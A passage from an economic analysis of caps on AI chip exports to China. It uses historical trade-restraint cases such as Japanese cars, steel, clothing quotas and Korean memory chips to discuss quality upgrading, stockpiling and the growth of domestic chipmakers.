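The restraint probably didn't cause all of the rise in quality. In theory, the level of quality depends on the size of the premium, so quality should rise when the premium rises and stop rising when the premium levels off. The jump in 1981 fits this theory. But the premium hardly changed in 1984 and mostly disappeared in 1985, and quality still rose by more than 3% each year, which looks like a trend that would have happened anyway. The restraint added only about 6% to quality by 1985 if that trend was about 3.5% a year, or about 18% if it was 1.3% a year, as in 1980.

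Berry and colleagues estimated that the restraint had no effect on prices until 1984. If so, λ was about zero in the years when quality rose fastest, which raises a further doubt. New models take years to develop, so Japanese companies may have started improving their cars because they expected the limit to bind later, but the simple theory doesn't cover such expectations.

*U.S. Strategic Trade Policy and Japanese Automobiles* (Kim, 1996) tracks prices for longer and finds that, after adjusting for quality, Japanese cars became steadily cheaper between 1981 and 1994. Their sticker prices therefore rose mostly because the cars got better, which Kim considers support for the theory. But Japanese exports were well below the limit by the late 1980s, and Toyota still launched its luxury brand, Lexus, in the United States in 1989, so Japanese carmakers seem to have also had their own reasons for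 moving upmarket.

Europe's limits on Japanese cars raise the same problem. *Price, Quality and Welfare Effects of European VERs on Japanese Autos* found upgrading between 1981 and 1983 in a sample of cars sold in France and Germany. Yet its data suggest that the French limit became strictly binding only around 1984, and that the German one was not binding before 1985. One possible explanation is that Japanese companies improved their cars for American buyers and sold the same models in Europe.

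### What did the upgrading cost buyers?

Under a cap, buyers get features that they would not have paid for at ordinary prices. Feenstra estimated that American buyers valued the added features at roughly 90% of what they added to the price. Buyers also lost by switching to more expensive models. For 1985, he estimated the combined loss at $501 per car on $1,608 worth of upgrading. Each year from 1982 on, the loss was between about a quarter and a third of the value of the upgrading. This loss is in addition to the rent that buyers paid to Japanese companies and the loss from buying fewer cars.

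These estimates compare the restraint with a percentage tariff that would have raised the overall price of Japanese cars by the same amount. Compared with a tariff that let in the same number of cars, the restraint could be better for buyers, because better cars give them more service from each import. This was a small consolation for American car buyers, but a government that caps chips to deny another country computing power would consider the same effect a failure.

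### Steel, shoes and clothing

Steel is better evidence on timing than cars, because steelmakers can change their product mix much faster than carmakers can design a new car. From 1969, Japan and the European Community limited the tonnage of steel they sent to the United States, but not its value. Prices ranged from $41 to $2,387 a ton, so exporters had plenty of room to shift to more expensive products.

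Boorstein and Feenstra (1987), in *Quality Upgrading and its Welfare Cost in U.S. Steel Imports, 1969-74*, tracked 116 categories of steel under an agreement that set quotas for Japan and the Europeans. In the agreement's first year, the average price per ton rose by 14.7%, about half of it because the mix had shifted toward better products. In 1971, President Nixon put a 10% surcharge on imports. Japan and the Europeans said this broke the agreement, and they exceeded their quotas. The quality of the mix fell by 4.1%, then rose again after the two sides renewed the agreement in 1972. Quality rose by 7.4% over the whole period and fell by 1.4% in the four years after 1974.

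The reversal in 1971 is the most convincing evidence, since a steady trend toward better steel couldn't explain it. The upgrading cost only around 1% of import spending, compared with a quota rent of nearly 7%. Later American steel quotas set separate limits for much narrower categories, which reduced upgrading but didn't eliminate it.

The evidence on shoes is mixed. The United States limited imports of non-rubber footwear from South Korea and Taiwan from 1977 to 1981. Bee Yan Aw and Mark Roberts (1986) used American import data and found a shift toward higher-quality shoes. De Melo and Winters (1989), in *Price and Quality Effects of VERs*, used Korean export records to compare shoes going to the United States with shoes going elsewhere. Their price index for Korean shoes sold to American buyers rose by about 13% a year under the limits and 5% a year otherwise, so the limits were clearly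 binding. But the mix of shoes hardly improved under the limits, while it improved by about 5% a year in other years. If anything, the limits were associated with slightly lower quality.

The slowdown also showed up in Korea's other markets, so the American restraint may not have caused it. De Melo and Winters offer two explanations that would also matter for chips. Changing what Korean factories made may have been too expensive for a restraint that lasted four years. The standard theory also assumes that exporters can trade permits freely. If they can't, and they care more about earning foreign currency than about profit, the theory no longer gives a clear prediction about the product mix.

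The cleanest test comes from American textile and clothing quotas under the Multifibre Arrangement, which ended in January 2005, a date known years in advance. Harrigan and Barrows (2009), in *Testing the theory of trade policy*, found that prices of Chinese goods in the categories that quotas had constrained fell by 38% that year, while prices in unconstrained categories changed little. The quality of the Chinese goods in the constrained categories also fell substantially, as we would expect if the quotas had been raising it. New exporters of cheap clothing may account for some of this drop, but they too could enter only once the quotas ended.

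Based on these cases, a binding cap on units probably shifts trade toward better products, but the effect is moderate and depends on whether permit holders can choose what to ship.

### What does the cap count?

A cap raises each product's price in proportion to how much of the cap that product uses. Buyers then shift toward whatever is valuable but doesn't count toward the cap. The table shows this for three invented chips. In each case the cap adds $15,000 to the price of the basic chip.

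| | Basic chip | Same TPP, more memory | Twice the TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 8,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
| Cost to supply | $10,000 | $14,000 | $20,000 |
| Price if the cap counts chips | $25,000 | $29,000 | $35,000 |
| Price if the cap counts TPP | $25,000 | $29,000 | $50,000 |
| Price if the cap counts dollars | $25,000 | $35,000 | $50,000 |

If the cap counts chips, both better versions become cheaper relative to the basic chip, and buyers want the strongest chip they can get. If it counts TPP, the chip with twice the computing power uses twice as much of the cap and still costs twice as much as the basic chip. The chip with more memory uses no more of the cap than the basic one, so its price premium over the basic chip falls from 40% to 16%. A cap on total value raises every price by the same percentage, so the price ratios don't change. Japan limited its leather shoe imports by value,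 so de Melo and Winters expected no change in the mix of shoes imported there.

The AI Diffusion Rule let each capped country use its TPP allocation on any chips. That would have rewarded buyers for choosing chips with more memory, faster links or lower electricity use for the same TPP. An H200 has about the same TPP as an H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, so each would have used about the same amount of a country's allocation. The caps never applied, so nobody could observe the effect.

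Under the January 2026 rule, by contrast, Nvidia can't use leftover room under the H100 cap to export more H200s. Falvey's argument requires one permit that covers several versions, so it doesn't apply between products. Each product has its own shadow price, much as each narrow category did under the later steel quotas.

The rule also makes it hard to improve a chip while keeping its name. The Bureau of Industry and Security sets ceilings only on TPP and memory bandwidth, but applicants must also report a chip's link speed, memory capacity and peak power use, and explain any changes since launch. The 50% test applies to the product with those specifications. A version with more memory would probably count as a new product, which the rule excludes. Even without that exclusion, its volume cap would be zero because it would have no American sales.

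The apparent limit of 75,000 chips for each pair of seller and buyer is different, because it seems to count chips. A company that could buy at most 75,000 chips from Nvidia would have reason to prefer H200s to H100s, even if H100s were cheap.

Buyers could also upgrade everything around the chip. Suppose faster networking costs $3,000 per chip and gets 8% more work out of it. For a $30,000 chip, the networking adds 10% to the cost, so it isn't worth buying. If a cap pushes the price of the chip to $45,000, the networking adds less than 7% and becomes worth buying. The same applies to cooling, storage and engineers who make software run more efficiently, none of which count toward an American chip cap.

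### The H20

Nvidia's earlier chips for China show how a seller responds when a government measures only some features. The rules at the time set thresholds rather than quotas, so Nvidia could sell as many chips as it liked if their specifications stayed below the thresholds. There was therefore no shadow price, but Nvidia had the same reason as a seller under a quota to invest in features that the rules left out.

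The October 2022 controls applied to chips that combined high computing power with fast links to other chips. Nvidia kept the computing power and slowed the links. The H800, its version of the H100 for China, could exchange data with other chips at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. A year later BIS dropped the link speed from its test and tightened the limits on computing power, using TPP and a second measure that divides TPP by the chip's area. Nvidia then did the opposite with the H20:

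| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | about 15,800 | about 2,370 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 96 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3,350 GB/s | 4,000 GB/s |
| Link speed | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s |

The H20's TPP was about 1% below 2,400, one of the new thresholds. The chip had 15% of the H100's computing power, but it had more and faster memory and full-speed links. This made it poor for training AI models but quite good for running them. A language model produces text one small piece at a time, and for each piece the chip must read much of the model from memory, so memory bandwidth often matters more than computing power.

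In April 2025 Washington began requiring licenses for the H20 and for any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth or link speed. The 2026 rule continues that approach with a ceiling on memory bandwidth, but it sets no ceiling on memory capacity or link speed. If BIS opened the rule to new chips, sellers would probably offer one with a TPP just under 21,000, as much memory as possible and very fast links.

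However, the 50% test would discourage a chip designed only for China. To send 100,000 of them there, a seller would first have to ship 200,000 to American customers. Few Americans would have wanted an H20 when they could buy an H100.

### Half a Chinese sale for every American sale

When the cap is tied to American sales, sellers can also respond by cutting their American prices to earn more permits. If the cap has a shadow price of $15,000, each extra American sale of the same product earns the seller half a permit, worth $7,500. The seller could therefore charge American customers $7,500 less than the chip costs to supply and still break even, because it would lose $15,000 on two American sales and earn $15,000 on the Chinese sale they allow.

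In effect, the rule would subsidize American sales of older chips at Chinese buyers' expense. Nvidia and AMD would have a reason to keep selling those chips after better ones came out, and to sell them cheaply to universities and startups. The subsidy would not apply to the newest chips, which exceed the performance ceilings.

Several things would limit this. A seller can't easily limit a discount to customers who would otherwise not have bought, so it would lose money on sales it was going to make anyway. A data center that is short of electricity won't want an old chip even at a low price. Making more old chips also takes factory capacity and memory that the seller could use for new ones. The choice is easier for a company that already has a stock of finished chips. If Nvidia had reached its ceiling with 300,000 H200s left over, it could sell 200,000 in the United States and the other 100,000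 in China.

For now, Nvidia has no such incentive, because it is far below its ceiling, so an extra permit is worth nothing to it. AMD might have one if BIS applies the 50% test when chips ship, because its approvals far exceed its estimated ceiling. AMD couldn't plausibly close that gap by discounting an aging chip, but selling even 20,000 more chips in the United States would let it send 10,000 more to China, about as many as ByteDance had received from Nvidia by August.

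### What the 2026 orders show

The applications that Congress published were for H200s and MI325Xs, which are among the strongest chips the rule lets BIS consider. A cap on chips should produce this pattern, but the applications are poor evidence of upgrading because these are also the two models on which Washington collects its 25%, which could explain the choice just as well. An even simpler explanation for the move from H20s to H200s is that the United States began to allow the better chip.

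Beijing's controls may have had more influence on the mix. Chinese companies had to explain why a domestic chip wouldn't meet their needs, which is easier when the imported chip is powerful. If Beijing also limits how many of these chips each company can get, as the reports suggest, buyers have the usual reason to ask for the best model available. But they had little choice of model, so we can't separate this effect from the others by looking at their orders.

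Spending on networking and other equipment would be a better sign, because no cap restricts it. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales are inconclusive because neither the number of chips nor the share of other hardware is public. For AMD, the sign would be a rise in American sales of the MI325X at unusually low prices. BIS would see those sales figures first, in AMD's license applications.

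## Do caps lead buyers to stockpile?

A volume cap can make buyers hurry, but it rarely makes AI chips worth storing, because they lose value too quickly. Buyers have a stronger reason to stockpile when they fear a complete cutoff. Between 2023 and 2025, Chinese companies ordered chips, memory and chipmaking machines ahead of American and Dutch controls. No volume cap has yet limited Nvidia's sales, so the best evidence on how caps affect the timing of purchases comes from caps on clothing.

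### Buying early, racing and storing

News reports use "stockpiling" for several behaviors. A company may buy before a limit starts, which moves next year's order into this year. It may rush to use an allowance before it expires or other buyers exhaust it. Or it may keep chips unused in case it can't buy any later. The buyer loses the most from keeping chips unused, because they sit idle in the meantime.

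The design of a limit affects which behavior to expect:

| Design | Likely response |
|---|---|
| Announced months before it starts | Buy before the start date |
| Feared, but with no known date | Buy early, and perhaps store |
| Annual, with one allowance shared by all buyers | Race at the start of each year |
| Annual, with an allowance for each buyer that expires | Rush at the end of the year |
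| Cumulative, with unused room carried over | Buy when the goods are needed |

Stockpiling also depends on whether buyers can trade or save their allowances. A company that can sell an unused allowance has no reason to use it on chips it doesn't want. A company that can save an allowance for later can hold that instead of chips, which take up space and become obsolete. But an allowance is worthless if the government bans the exports, so a company that fears a ban will still want to stockpile chips.

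The AI Diffusion Rule would have encouraged early buying, because BIS published it four months before companies had to comply. It would also have encouraged buyers in each capped country to race each other, because they would have shared one allocation through 2027. The January 2026 cap on sales to China has no annual deadline, and Nvidia's room under it shrinks only when Nvidia uses it, not when AMD sells chips. Chinese buyers might race each other for the remaining room if the cap became binding. For now, they have more reason to worry that Washington will withdraw the policy.

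### When is a chip worth storing?

Suppose a company buys a chip for $30,000 and stores it for a year. Financing the purchase costs 5%, or $1,500. If sales continue, newer models reduce the chip's value by 30%, to $21,000, and the company has lost $10,500 by buying a year early. If the government cuts off sales, the stored chip is worth $50,000, and the company has gained $18,500 after financing costs.

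Storing the chip pays only if the chance of a cutoff is higher than

cost of holding ÷ (value after a cutoff − value without one)

= 10,500 ÷ (50,000 − 21,000) = about 36%

That is a high probability for a company with only rumors to go on. A lower one is enough if the cutoff would hurt the buyer more, such as 15% for a chip that would be worth $90,000 afterward. The threshold also falls if the wait is shorter. Holding the $30,000 chip for three months costs a quarter as much as holding it for a year, so it is worthwhile if the chance of a cutoff is above about 12%. Buyers are therefore likely to stockpile mainly when they expect a decision soon.

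A company also has less reason to stockpile chips if it expects its rivals to do so. If many companies have chips in storage when a cutoff comes, the shortage is milder and each chip is worth less than $50,000.

A cap gives buyers less reason to stockpile chips when there is no threat of a ban. At these rates, storing a chip breaks even only if the price of a new one rises by 50% in a year (1.05 ÷ 0.7 = 1.5). In the market from the first section, halving the cap from 600,000 chips to 300,000 would raise the price from $35,000 to $42,500, only 21%. Even buyers who were certain of that change would do better to wait.

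The 30% loss assumes that newer models are on sale, but the American rule keeps Nvidia's newer chips out of China. If an H200 lost only 10% of its value each year there, a 17% price rise would be enough to make storing it worthwhile, and halving the cap would raise the price by at least that much. Letting in only older chips therefore makes them more attractive to stockpile.

### Why not just plug it in?

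Most buyers would do better to install the chips early than to store them. Suppose the chip in the example would bring in $8,000 in its first year, after electricity and other running costs. Buying early then costs the company $2,500 instead of $10,500 if no cutoff comes, and a 9% chance of a cutoff is enough to justify it. If the chip would bring in more than $10,500 that year, buying early is profitable even with no threat of a cutoff.

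Installing chips early works only if the company has a data center with enough space and power, and chips in use can fail. But early installation is so much cheaper than storing them that large stocks of idle chips usually mean something has gone wrong, such as a late building or a missing permit.

It also makes stockpiling hard to identify from outside. In November 2023, a month after the US tightened its export rules, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the company had one of the largest inventories of AI chips in China. He said it had enough Nvidia H800s to develop its Hunyuan model for at least a couple more generations. Such an "inventory" can include chips already training models.

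### Imports ahead of a possible tariff

Economists have measured early buying most carefully for tariffs. In the 1990s, the United States decided every year whether to keep its normal tariffs on Chinese goods. If it had refused, many tariffs would have risen sharply. Alessandria, Khan and Khederlarian (2024), in *Taking Stock of Trade Policy Uncertainty*, found that imports rose before each decision and fell after each renewal. The percentage swing in imports from peak to trough was 62% of the possible tariff change, which implies a swing of about 19% for a product whose tariff might have risen by 30 percentage points.

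Importers did this even though they thought a refusal was unlikely. The estimated chance of one averaged 3.2% a year. Alessandria and colleagues report in an earlier summary that it peaked at 11% in 1994 and was negligible by the end of the decade.

Such small risks can matter because most goods are cheap to hold for a few weeks. If a $100 box of shirts costs $1 to store and finance for a month, and the tariff would add $30, ordering a month early saves money on average when the chance of the tariff is above 3.3%. A chip that loses 30% of its value in a year costs about three times as much to hold for a month, relative to its price.

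Alessandria and colleagues also found more stockpiling in goods that are easier to store. They explain this with a standard inventory model, in which a company lets its stock run down to a set level and then places a large order. If a tariff might be coming, the company places that order sooner. Imports may then drop sharply even if the tariff never arrives, because companies are already well stocked. A fall in sales after a deadline is therefore weak evidence that a restriction has reduced demand.

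### Eighty million garments

The clearest example of buyers racing for a quota came after the Multifibre Arrangement ended in January 2005. Chinese clothing poured into Europe, and in June the European Union and China agreed to new limits that let imports in ten categories grow by 8% to 12.5% a year until the end of 2007.

European licensing began only in July. Traders shipped what they could in the weeks before it started, and the year's allowance for some categories, including pullovers, ran out almost at once. By late August, 75 million to 80 million garments were stuck at European ports and in customs warehouses. Many belonged to retailers that had already paid for them and needed them for the autumn.

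In September, the two sides agreed to let the clothes in and to count about half of them against later or unused allowances. Some of those allowances were borrowed from 2006, so the rush used up part of the next year's quota.

Racing explains only part of the pile. Retailers order clothes months ahead, so some orders dated from before anyone knew there would be a limit. But the limit's design made the problem worse. Importers shared each allowance, and China did not start controlling its own exports until July, so nobody rationed shipments for several weeks. Each trader had good reason to ship early, although together they were sure to exceed the limit.

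### Orders before October 2023

In August 2023, two months before the United States tightened its chip rules, the Financial Times reported that the Chinese technology companies Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, partly because they feared new controls. About $1 billion was for delivery in 2023 of some 100,000 A800s, a chip Nvidia had slowed down to meet the 2022 rules. The other $4 billion was for chips to be delivered in 2024.

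That left most of the order at risk of being blocked. BIS announced the new rules on October 17 with a 30-day delay, which would have allowed a last rush of shipments. On October 23, it told Nvidia that the restrictions on its main data-center chips applied immediately. A government can prevent early buying this way, but doing so breaks contracts that were legal when the companies signed them.

The orders also came during the boom that followed ChatGPT, when American companies were buying as many chips as they could get. Chinese companies would have wanted a lot of chips in 2023 even without the threat of controls. Fear of new rules probably affected the timing of their orders more than the number of chips they wanted.

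### The H20

Buyers had no final deadline before the next cutoff. On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 in China, and on April 14 it said the requirement would last indefinitely, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. Thomas Martin, a portfolio manager at Globalt Investments, told Fortune (2025) that the change had caught Nvidia somewhat off guard.

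Nvidia's accounts show how much trade the decision interrupted. In its results for the quarter to April 27, Nvidia (2025) reported:

| H20 sales to China | Amount |
|---|---|
| Sold in the quarter before the license requirement | $4.6 billion |
| Planned for the same quarter but not shipped | $2.5 billion |
| Expected loss of sales in the next quarter | about $8.0 billion |

These add up to $15.1 billion. The Information, a technology publication, reported that Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of 2025. The two figures are close, and if both are right, less than a third of the orders arrived before the cutoff.

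The timing of shipments also suggests that buyers didn't manage to stockpile before the rule. Nvidia sold about $63 million of H20s a day up to April 9 and had planned to ship about $140 million a day for the rest of the quarter. Companies often ship more at the end of a quarter, but if buyers had rushed successfully, the larger deliveries would have come first.

Fear of a ban was only one reason for the orders. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and its success led many Chinese companies to start running AI models themselves. The H20 was well suited to that work. Since the new demand and the rumors of controls came in the same months, it is impossible to tell from the orders how much each contributed.

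Nvidia was left with the unsold stock. It expected $5.5 billion in charges and recorded $4.5 billion, for excess H20 inventory and supplies it had promised to buy. This cut its adjusted gross margin for the quarter from 71.3% to 61.0%. The H20 had few other customers because Nvidia had designed it mainly for China. Fortune reported that Nvidia sold some H20s elsewhere that summer, for a benefit of only $180 million.

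Licenses began to arrive in July, but by then Beijing was discouraging purchases. Nvidia said on its *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that H20 sales were only about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025 and that large orders had never materialized.

The H20 stock therefore built up by accident, because Nvidia expected normal trade to continue. Nvidia seems to have learned from this. Reuters reported in January 2026 that it wanted Chinese customers to pay in full when they ordered H200s, which would leave them with most of the loss if either government blocked delivery.

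### Memory and machines keep better

A company that fears losing access to foreign chips can also store what it needs to make its own. In the holding example, a slower loss of value makes a large difference. These rates are invented, with each item costing $30,000 and worth $50,000 after a cutoff:

| Item | Value lost in a year | Chance of a cutoff needed to justify storage |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip | 30% | 36% |
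| High-bandwidth memory | 10% | 20% |
| Chipmaking machine | 5% | 14% |

Memory keeps its value better for Chinese chip designers because they have few other sources. An older generation still works in processors designed for it, even if Nvidia has moved on. Stored memory may also be meant for processors that factories haven't made yet, so storing it doesn't necessarily leave computing power idle.

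Chinese companies had time to stockpile high-bandwidth memory before US export controls took effect. In August 2024, Reuters reported that Huawei, Baidu and others had been stocking up on Samsung's high-bandwidth memory since early that year, and that China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's revenue from it in the first half. BIS announced the controls on December 2 and gave companies until December 31 to comply. The research firm SemiAnalysis later estimated that China had obtained about 13 million stacks, enough for roughly 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors, which use eight stacks each. This is the best example of actual stockpiling in the chip trade, since Huawei could not use all of the memory at once.

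Chipmaking machines last even longer. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the lithography machines that print circuits onto chips, says almost all the systems it has sold in the past 30 years are still in use. Because a machine can produce chips for many years, buying one early protects against a much longer cutoff than buying a chip does. That protection depends on maintenance, however, and a government can also restrict spare parts and engineers' visits.

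The Netherlands announced in March 2023 that it would restrict exports of some of ASML's chipmaking machines. The license requirement began on September 1, though ASML could ship under existing licenses until the end of the year. China's share of ASML's system sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third.

ASML attributed that to a backlog of Chinese orders, although it looks like a rush to beat the deadline. For years the company could fill only about half of its Chinese orders. When customers elsewhere delayed their deliveries in 2023, it used the spare machines to catch up. China's share was still 49% in the first half of 2024, after the deadline, and most of those purchases were older models that the rules didn't cover. If buyers had only been rushing to beat the deadline, demand would have slumped afterwards. Chinese factories may have feared further controls on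 the older models too, or they may simply have been expanding.

### Brought forward, or permitted late?

Nvidia's sales to China in 2026 rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter to October 25 and then stopped. The evidence suggests that these were delayed sales rather than early ones, although a rush to stockpile would follow the same pattern.

Buyers had American approval by May but had to wait until July for Beijing to relent. In August, Nvidia's forecast for the October quarter still assumed no data-center computing revenue from China.

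The amounts were also too small to stockpile. The Information reported in July that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). A company that has an American license for 75,000 chips but receives only 10,000 is unlikely to store many of them.

Prices also suggest that buyers had not built up large stockpiles by October. Stockpiles that large should have reduced demand and pushed prices down, but H200 servers in mainland China still cost about three times as much as a year before. That figure comes from one person's account of an unofficial market, though it would have to be badly wrong if buyers really had more chips than they needed.

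Buyers may still have ordered sooner because they feared the offer wouldn't last. The sales figures don't show whether they did, because Beijing decided when the chips could enter China.

The 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong are a stockpile, but they are more like the clothes at European ports than a reserve someone chose to build. At $30,000 each, they would be worth $18 billion, and with the holding costs in the example, keeping them there would cost about $525 million a month. The actual cost may be lower because the shortage in mainland China has raised H200 prices, but the owners benefit only if they can get the chips across the border.

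### Did caps or expected bans cause it?

Almost all of the early buying in the chip trade preceded a ban or a license requirement. The orders of 2023, the memory purchases of 2024 and the H20 orders of early 2025 all came when the United States had no volume cap on sales to China. The cap that began in January 2026 hasn't been binding for Nvidia, so Nvidia's buyers have had no reason to rush to buy before it is reached. Caps can cause a rush, as the clothing case shows, but so far they explain little or none of the stockpiling of AI chips.

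The latest large orders also look more like a response to possible bans. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a list price of over $35 billion in total, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne. These cards are weaker than the H200 and comply with the export rules. The H20 also complied until April 9, 2025, so buyers have a reason to order several years' worth now in case the rules change again. But the companies may simply want the cards because they can't get enough H200s. Their motive will be clearer once the cards arrive, since a company that needs them as substitutes will install them right away.

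## Do caps speed the growth of domestic chipmakers?

A cap on imported chips lets domestic chipmakers charge more and leaves them customers that importers can't serve. It speeds their growth only if they can make more chips, and Chinese chipmakers are short of advanced machines and memory. Even so, they have won about half of their home market. The American volume cap can't explain this because it hasn't been binding. The likelier causes are the American ban on better chips, Beijing's import limits and Chinese subsidies.

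### A higher price and a protected market

In the example market (P = 50 − Q/40, in thousands of dollars and thousands of chips), imports cost $20,000 each. Now add domestic chipmakers whose chips do the same work and whose supply follows

Q = 20(P − 20)

At $20,000 they make nothing. Every $1,000 on the price makes another 20,000 chips worth producing.

| | Price | Imports | Domestic sales | Total chips |
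|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free trade | $20,000 | 1,200,000 | 0 | 1,200,000 |
| Cap of 600,000 imports | $30,000 | 600,000 | 200,000 | 800,000 |
| Ban | $40,000 | 0 | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| Ban, with domestic capacity of 200,000 | $45,000 | 0 | 200,000 | 200,000 |

With domestic producers in the market, the cap raises the price to $30,000 instead of $35,000, because their chips relieve part of the shortage. Domestic firms supply one more chip for every three imported chips that the cap or the ban keeps out.

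A cap also reserves any growth in demand for domestic firms. If a boom makes every chip worth $10,000 more to its buyer, domestic sales under the cap rise from 200,000 to about 333,000, because imports can't increase. A $10,000 fee on each import would also give domestic firms 200,000 sales before the boom, but their sales would stay at 200,000 afterwards, because buyers could get as many imports as they wanted at $30,000. In a fast-growing market, a fixed cap therefore protects domestic firms more each year.

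Extra sales can lower a chipmaker's costs by giving it more production experience. Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated in 1994 that the cost of making a memory chip fell by about 20% each time a company doubled its total past output. If a chipmaker has made 200,000 AI chips and each now costs $30,000 to make, that rate of learning would bring the cost down to $20,000 after about 500,000 more. That would take two and a half years at 200,000 chips a year, or half as long at 400,000. But Irwin and Klenow also found that experience with one generation of memory chip usually helped little with the next, so a company can become very good at making an old chip and still be behind on newer ones.

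A larger market also makes more research worthwhile, because designing a chip costs the same however many the company sells. If a design costs $1 billion and each chip earns $5,000 before design costs, the company must sell 200,000 chips to break even. If it could sell 400,000, it could spend $2 billion on the design and still break even.

### When factories can't expand

If domestic capacity is limited to 200,000 chips, replacing the cap with a ban raises the price from $30,000 to $45,000 and adds no domestic chips. Domestic chipmakers' profit rises from $1 billion to $4 billion, which they could spend on new factories. But if they lack a machine that no one will sell them, the extra money won't add much capacity soon.

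Restrictions on a chipmaker's supplies can also cancel the help it gets from restrictions on its rivals. Economists call the net result effective protection. If controls on machines and memory add $10,000 to the cost of every domestic chip, domestic sales under the cap of 600,000 fall from 200,000 to about 67,000. Washington has restricted both the Nvidia chips that Huawei competes with and the equipment Huawei needs to make its own.

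### French cotton

The best historical evidence that temporary protection can build an industry comes from the Napoleonic Wars, when France used a blockade to try to keep British goods out of continental Europe. British cotton yarn still got in, but by longer and more expensive routes. The cost of trading with Britain rose steeply in northern France, while the routes to the south hardly changed.

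In *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (2018), Juhász used this difference to compare French regions before and after the wars. Because the blockade's effect on each region depended on shipping routes, she avoided the usual problem that governments choose which industries to protect. Regions that gained more protection added more mechanized spinning capacity. According to her 2015 working paper, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the trade shock added about as many spindles as the average region had at the end of the blockade.

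The advantage lasted. Juhász (2015) estimated that each extra spindle a region had in 1812 because of the blockade led to about three more in 1840 and five or six more in 1887. The protected regions also had higher industrial output per person, but only until the second half of the century. France put tariffs on British cotton goods when the wars ended, so these regional results don't prove that French mills could have survived free trade, although rising French cotton exports suggest that some could.

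Until 1843, Britain also banned the export of spinning machines and the emigration of skilled workers. The French could get blueprints and hire a few English and Irish engineers, but they lacked the practical knowledge gained from running the machines. In 1790, France had about 900 spinning jennies, compared with 18,000 in Britain.

Juhász told the American Economic Association (2017) that her result should not be used to argue for protection today, because multinational companies can now move technology and people around the world, which gives countries quicker ways to catch up. She also said the argument only works for countries behind the technological frontier. China is behind in AI chips, and American controls limit the help it can get from foreign companies, so her warning applies less to China than to most countries. Equipment is a bigger difference between French spinning and Chinese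 chipmaking. An early spinning jenny cost about seven weeks of a spinner's wages and could be built in French workshops, whereas no Chinese company can yet make the most advanced lithography machines in commercial quantities.

### Using less of what is scarce

Buyers may also respond to a shortage by finding ways to use less of the restricted good. Manufacturers need rare earths for magnets, electronics and catalysts, and China supplied nearly all of the world's supply when it tightened its export limits in 2010, after a territorial dispute with Japan. Prices outside China rose to between 10 and 45 times their earlier level, and China didn't relax the limits until 2015, after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

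*Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025) compared industries that depended heavily on rare earths with industries that didn't. Outside China, the dependent industries filed many more patents for ways to use less of these metals or replace them. Their exports also grew faster. An industry one standard deviation more dependent than average gained about 0.35 percentage points of export growth a year between 2010 and 2018, compared with the years before. Similar industries in China, where rare earths were plentiful, had no such gain.

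The result depends on buyers having few alternatives. When a manufacturer can't easily replace a metal, a high price makes it very profitable to invent a way to use less of it. AI companies are in a similar position, because a model can't run without computing power. The closest parallel to the rare-earth patents is therefore Chinese research on models that need fewer chips, which could defeat part of the purpose of a chip cap without helping Huawei.

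Rival producers had a harder time. The American company Molycorp reopened a rare-earth mine in California when prices were high and went bankrupt in 2015 after they collapsed. Its Australian competitor Lynas survived with the help of Japanese loans. A chipmaker deciding whether to build a factory faces the same risk if the government that capped exports might lift the cap. Beijing can reduce that risk by promising to keep imports out whatever Washington does.

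### Korea's memory chips

A limit on one country's exports can help a competitor in a third country. In 1986, the United States and Japan agreed to stop Japanese companies from selling memory chips below cost. The US Commerce Department set minimum prices for each Japanese company, and MITI, the ministry that had run the car restraint, pressed them to produce less. By 1988, memory chips were scarce and expensive.

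Most American producers had already left the business, so the high prices helped Japanese companies and the few remaining American ones, such as Micron and Texas Instruments. They also helped South Korean companies. Samsung had begun making memory chips a few years earlier with a design licensed from Micron, and had lost a lot of money on them. The shortage let it recover those losses and pay for the next generation of chips. Korean companies went from almost nothing in 1985 to about a fifth of the world market in the early 1990s, and Samsung became the largest producer.

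This case is weaker evidence than the French one because there is no comparison group. Samsung had decided to enter before the agreement, Korean conglomerates could afford years of losses, and the strong yen made Japanese chips more expensive anyway. The agreement probably sped up Korea's entry without causing it. Unlike Huawei's manufacturers, Samsung could also buy the same machines as its Japanese rivals, so higher prices quickly led to more chips.

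A limit on American chips could also benefit chipmakers outside China. *Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025) models a complete break in semiconductor trade between the United States and China. In the model, American companies lose about $77 billion of sales in the first year, but mainland Chinese companies gain only $9 billion of that. Most of the rest goes to companies in South Korea, Europe, Taiwan and Japan. The Chinese share would probably be larger for AI chips, because American rules also cover many foreign-made chips.

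### Did the car restraint bring Japanese factories?

In 1980, no Japanese company assembled cars in the United States. A decade later all the major ones did, and American Compass credits the export restraint. Cars built in America didn't count toward the limit, so a company that had used up its allocation could sell more only by building a factory there. American Compass counts eight assembly plants, more than $25 billion of investment in 2022 dollars, and over 100,000 jobs by 1991, most of them at suppliers.

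City Journal, a magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, disputes this. It argues that American demand for small cars was reason enough to build cars in the United States, citing Volkswagen, which the restraint never covered. Volkswagen bought a Pennsylvania plant from Chrysler in 1976 and was making 800 cars a day there by 1978. The magazine accepts that the restraint made Japanese factories arrive sooner, but argues that buyers paid too much for that.

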